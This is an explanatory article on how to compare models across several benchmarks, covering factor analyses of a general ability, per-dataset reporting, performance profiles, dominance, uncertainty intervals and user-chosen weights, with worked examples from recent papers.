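Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, its 2025 analysis of the data behind ECI, uses principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were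 good at working as agents and poor at vision and mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a stronger pattern on five well-known benchmarks, where the first component captured 90% of the variance among 19 models. Krakauer then repeated the analysis by period, using four benchmarks that covered general knowledge, mathematics and programming:

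| Period | Models | Variance captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the fall to models that specialise in reasoning, but acknowledges that four models are too few to support this. Leading models were also close to full marks on some of these benchmarks by then, and small errors can hide a correlation when scores bunch together.

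The high figures probably overstate the evidence for a single ability, because they come from models of different ages. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. A model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at both coding and chemistry even if the two skills are unrelated.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used a much larger sample of more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has six benchmarks. They compared several explanations of which questions the models got right, including these three:

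| Explanation | Misfit to the correlations (lower is better) | AUC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability plus one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A general ability helps explain why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. But predictions of individual answers are more accurate when they also account for strengths on particular benchmarks. Many of the 4,000 models are modified copies of the same few originals, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

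Even a dominant first component doesn't show that one underlying skill drives the scores. Epoch AI suggests that models may have a general ability that improves everything at once, or that developers may work separately on many skills because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, though Epoch AI takes Claude's profile as weak evidence for the second explanation.

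Using a single ability scale hardly affects the ranking of models released years apart, since the newer one usually wins on nearly everything. It matters much more among the top models. In the Rosetta Stone estimates, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. A model's particular strength in coding or vision can easily outweigh a difference that small, but an index with one ability per model treats that strength as noise.

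## Reporting each dataset separately

Reporting every score separately shows where each model does well and doesn't require assuming that a point means the same thing on two datasets. But the scores alone don't show what a point on each dataset represents.

### What to publish with the scores

Ou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOrgBench*, tested how well AI agents sort scattered records into folders. The 150 tasks use meeting recaps, discussion threads about software issues, and design proposals. Each agent paired one of nine language models with one of five harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools. The score, out of 100, measures agreement with the original folder structure. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest average with every harness. These are the scores of five other models, averaged over the harnesses:

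| | Recaps | Threads | Designs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 48.8 | 72.9 | 92.7 | 71.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 53.2 | 62.5 | 92.7 | 69.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 40.0 | 65.6 | 91.9 | 65.8 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 39.0 | 51.0 | 78.1 | 56.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.3 | 48.1 | 77.9 | 55.1 |
| Text-only baseline | 26.9 | 34.0 | 71.0 | 44.0 |

The baseline groups records by the words they share, without using a language model. Haiku 4.5 beats the baseline by 14 points on threads and only 7 on designs, even though the model seems far better at designs.

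A reader who wants to judge whether points are comparable needs the full score matrix and, for each dataset, the following:

| Information | What a reader can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Chance level | How much of a score guessing would earn |
| Prevalence | What a point of AUC is worth, and how far AUPRC or F1 would shift on other data |
| A simple baseline | How much of a score takes little skill |
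| Best known score | How much room is left for improvement |
| Uncertainty | Whether a gap between two models could be chance |

A baseline is especially useful for metrics without an obvious chance level. In *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?*, Halady, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested six models that infer an image task from one worked example. Their baseline ignores the question and returns the example's answer. When estimating depth in indoor photographs, it had an error of 1.60, and five of the six models did worse.

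### Performance profiles

Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, call it a "gross omission" to leave out the full table for a small test set, but find that such tables overwhelm readers when the test set is large. Their alternative is to draw a curve for each program. They designed it for running times, but it works for error rates too:

ratio = model's error on a dataset / lowest error of any model on that dataset

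ρ(τ) = share of datasets on which the model's ratio is at most τ

The curve ρ is the model's performance profile. Suppose two models have these errors on five datasets:

| | Datasets 1 to 3 | Datasets 4 and 5 | ρ(1) | ρ(2) | ρ(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 30% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| B | 12% | 10% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

The value at τ = 1 is the share of datasets on which a model has the lowest error, and A's is higher. But B's error is never more than 1.33 times the lowest, while A's is three times the lowest on two datasets.

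Dolan and Moré used performance profiles to compare four optimisation programs on 44 problems. LOQO was the fastest on about 61% of them. MINOS was the most efficient choice if solving 75% of the problems was enough, and SNOPT solved over 90% given enough time. A single average would have hidden these differences. *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) describes performance profiles as among the most widely adopted tools in its field.

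Changing the results on one of N datasets moves a profile by at most 1/N, so an outlier can't dominate it. Like a geometric mean of errors, a profile ignores differences in how serious mistakes are and treats doubling the error as equally bad on every dataset. The ratio of a model's error to the best model's error is also undefined on a dataset where the best model makes no mistakes.

Profiles also depend on which models are compared. Suppose we add model C, with an error of 5% on datasets 1 to 3 and 40% on the other two. B's error is now 2.4 times the lowest on the first three datasets, so its ρ(2) falls from 100% to 40%. A's stays at 60%, which puts A ahead of B at τ = 2, although neither model's errors have changed.

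### Dominance on every dataset

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every dataset and better on at least one. No choice of units can reverse their order.

In the folder-sorting results, dominance ranks seven of the ten pairs of language models. Sonnet 5.5 dominates Haiku 5.5, and both dominate MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and Haiku 4.5. Grok 4.7 also dominates those last two. Dominance can't rank Grok 4.7 against Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, or MAI-Code-1.1-Flash against Haiku 4.5.

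Dominance becomes rarer as datasets are added. If one model has a 95% chance of scoring higher than another on any dataset, and the results are independent, it will score higher on all three of three datasets 86% of the time, but on all 57 MMLU subjects only 5% of the time. A model can also dominate by chance when its lead on a dataset is small, as with Haiku 5.5, which beats Haiku 4.5 on recaps by just 0.7 points.

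### Generalized stochastic dominance

Stochastic dominance ranks more pairs by comparing the models' scores in sorted order instead of dataset by dataset. Suppose A has accuracies of 90%, 70% and 80% on three datasets, and B has 75%, 85% and 65%. B wins on the second dataset, so neither model dominates dataset by dataset. But in sorted order, A's scores are 90%, 80% and 70%, each higher than B's corresponding score of 85%, 75% or 65%. A therefore has the higher average value under any rule that gives more value to higher accuracies and uses the same values on all datasets.

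This comparison assumes that an accuracy of 85% means the same on every dataset. Suppose the second dataset has two classes and the others have ten. After chance correction, A scores 89%, 40% and 78%, and B scores 72%, 70% and 61%. A's best score is higher than B's, but its worst is now lower, so the comparison no longer ranks the two models. Differences in difficulty between datasets cancel when we compare averages, but not in this comparison.

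Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, extend the idea to several metrics at once, such as accuracy and AUC. They consider every way of assigning a value to a model's results on a dataset that meets two conditions:

- Results that are at least as good on every metric get at least as high a value.
- Where differences in a metric are meaningful, larger improvements add at least as much value as smaller ones.

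One classifier ranks above another if its average value over the datasets is at least as high under every permitted assignment of values. A linear program checks this by searching for the assignment least favourable to the first classifier. If each classifier is ahead under some assignment, neither ranks above the other. This usually happens when one is better on accuracy and the other on AUC, because the conditions on the assignments don't fix how much each metric counts.

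The result for two classifiers doesn't depend on which others are in the comparison, which is an advantage over average ranks. But the method doesn't answer the commensurability objection, because it requires scores that are already commensurable across datasets or have been made so. Jansen and colleagues believe this is possible when researchers specify the problem in enough detail. With a single metric whose differences are fully meaningful, the method essentially reduces to comparing averages.

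They also prove that the ranking doesn't change under random offsets and rescalings that are independent of how the datasets arise. This result doesn't cover chance levels or prevalence, because those are properties of the datasets.

### Uncertainty in averages

Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated the uncertainty in VTAB's averages for 16 image models on 19 tasks. They used the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing a new test set of the same size from each task's examples, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the average. They didn't have the models' individual answers, so they simulated answers that matched the published accuracies.

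| | Mean accuracy | Mean after min-max scaling | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sup-Rotation-100% | 68.0 | 88.4 | 3.8 |
| Sup-Exemplar-100% | 67.6 | 89.5 | 3.9 |
| Sup-100% | 66.4 | 85.1 | 5.0 |
| Rotation | 60.4 | 77.6 | 4.9 |

The top two models swap places after scaling, but neither lead is secure. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.1 to 0.8 points before scaling and from −2.1 to 0.0 after it. These intervals reflect only uncertainty from the choice of test images, not how the models would compare on other tasks.

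Longjohn and colleagues also recommend Bayesian hierarchical models, which pull noisy results on small datasets towards prior expectations. In their example, model B is better than model A on one of three tasks, and the Bayesian interval detects this while the bootstrap interval doesn't. However, they chose priors that put B's accuracy at about 52.5% and A's at 50%. Each prior carried as much weight as 4,000 answers, but the task had only 200 questions, so the conclusion comes largely from the priors.

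The size of the uncertainty also depends on what counts as one observation. In the ICML workshop paper *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared 15 language models on 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, with 100 wordings of the prompt. They tested every pair of models and gave each model a range of plausible ranks, based on how many others were significantly better or worse.

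Treating all 570,000 answers per model as separate observations left each model with only one plausible rank. Averaging each model's answers within a subject and treating the 57 subjects as the observations gave overlapping ranges of ranks, and three models could plausibly have been fourth. The mean differences were identical in both analyses. The first analysis describes only these questions, while the second also applies to other subjects if MMLU's subjects resemble a random sample of them.

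On 27 of the 57 subjects, including virology, at least 14 of the 15 models could plausibly have been in the top three. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest ranking the models on the other 30 subjects. This gives a clearer ranking but raises the weight of each of those subjects from 1/57 to 1/30. A subject on which models tie may also still matter to users.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, also estimate the range of ranks a model would have on a new dataset. On TabArena, which compares 44 models on 51 tabular datasets, RealMLP, a neural network, and CatBoost, which combines decision trees, had identical overall ranges. But on a dataset about airline customers, RealMLP's range had a width of 1 and CatBoost's a width of 6. The method needs no shared unit because it uses ranks within each dataset, although those ranks depend on which models are compared. Their settings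 guarantee only that a range covers the rank on a new dataset at least 45% of the time.

### What recent benchmarks publish

Halady and colleagues had a strong reason not to average raw scores, since their 12 tasks use measures as different as overlap between image regions, depth error and image similarity. They publish the results for each task and average the models' ranks. SD-VICL came first, and PromptDiffusion ranked below the baseline that copies the example's answer. The ranks don't show whether any model solved a task. No model could rotate an image by 90 degrees, but the best of them still ranks well on that task.

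Averaging within groups of benchmarks is another compromise. *ABot-ER* (2026), which introduces a model that helps robots reason about their surroundings, summarises twelve benchmarks as separate means for perception, planning and execution. It reports the highest mean for its model in all three groups, so the model's first place doesn't depend on how the groups are weighted, but it does assume equal weights within each group.

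Ou and colleagues go furthest towards separate reporting, with columns for each family of tasks and an average beside them. They use the same metric throughout, but the baselines show that a score of 70 means something very different on recaps than on designs.

### Why a table is not enough

Readers of a table still have to combine the columns, and many will do it by eye, either by counting the bold numbers, which ranks methods by wins, or by skimming for generally high scores, which is roughly averaging. Longjohn and colleagues set aside whether a single summary is a good idea, because they accept that people will compare aggregates anyway. An informal average has the same problems as a published one, and nobody can check its weights.

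Large benchmarks also produce too many separate scores to take in at once. TabArena, with 44 models and 51 datasets, has 2,244. Pairwise displays such as the Multiple Comparison Matrix help, but they grow with the number of models. Anyone choosing one model for several tasks must still decide whether its wins matter more than its losses, which requires weighting them.

Detailed results can also make a benchmark easier to game. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked copies of four language-model leaderboards. Their program submitted thousands of systems that each sent every question to one of two language models at random, then used the scores to build a final system by majority vote. In one version, the program received the overall score only when it set a new record, while in the other it received the scores on each task for every submission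 that no earlier one dominated.

When the attack used the scores on each task, the final system came first on the reused test questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials, averaged over the four leaderboards, compared with 49% when it used only the overall records. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development causes the same problem. The attack is still a reason to replace test questions regularly when a leaderboard publishes detailed scores.

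### Weights chosen by the user

A leaderboard can publish the table and let users set the weights. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, built an interface that does this for LMArena, where visitors vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They first analysed 135,634 votes and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development, so the site's mix of visitors gives those topics a large weight in the overall ranking. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, and voters still picked a winner 79% of the time.

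In the interface, users choose types of prompt, weight them and watch the ranking change. A study with ten practitioners suggested that this helped them look beyond the overall ranking, but it didn't test whether they chose better models.

Each dataset's weight must reflect how much a one-point improvement on it is worth, not how important the dataset feels. For error rates, the weight can be the frequency of a task times the harm done by a mistake. Most users don't know their weights exactly, so they should also check whether other plausible weights change the winner. Longjohn and colleagues do this with a triangular map for VTAB's three groups of tasks. Each point in the triangle is one set of weights, coloured by the winning model, or grey where the top two are too close to separate. Rotation, sixth by mean accuracy, wins when images that test scene structure get most of the weight.

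A user choosing between Sonnet and Grok for sorting records can compare the models by hand. They tie on designs, Grok leads by 4.4 points on recaps, and Sonnet leads by 10.4 on threads. Grok is better only if a recap point is worth more than about 2.4 thread points. A user who is sure that a point on one dataset is never worth more than two points on another can pick Sonnet without choosing exact weights.

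That conclusion also depends on how reliable the leads are. The 50 thread tasks come from only three parent issues, so Sonnet's lead might be quite different on other software projects. If that lead were half as large, Grok would come out ahead if a recap point were worth more than about 1.2 thread points.
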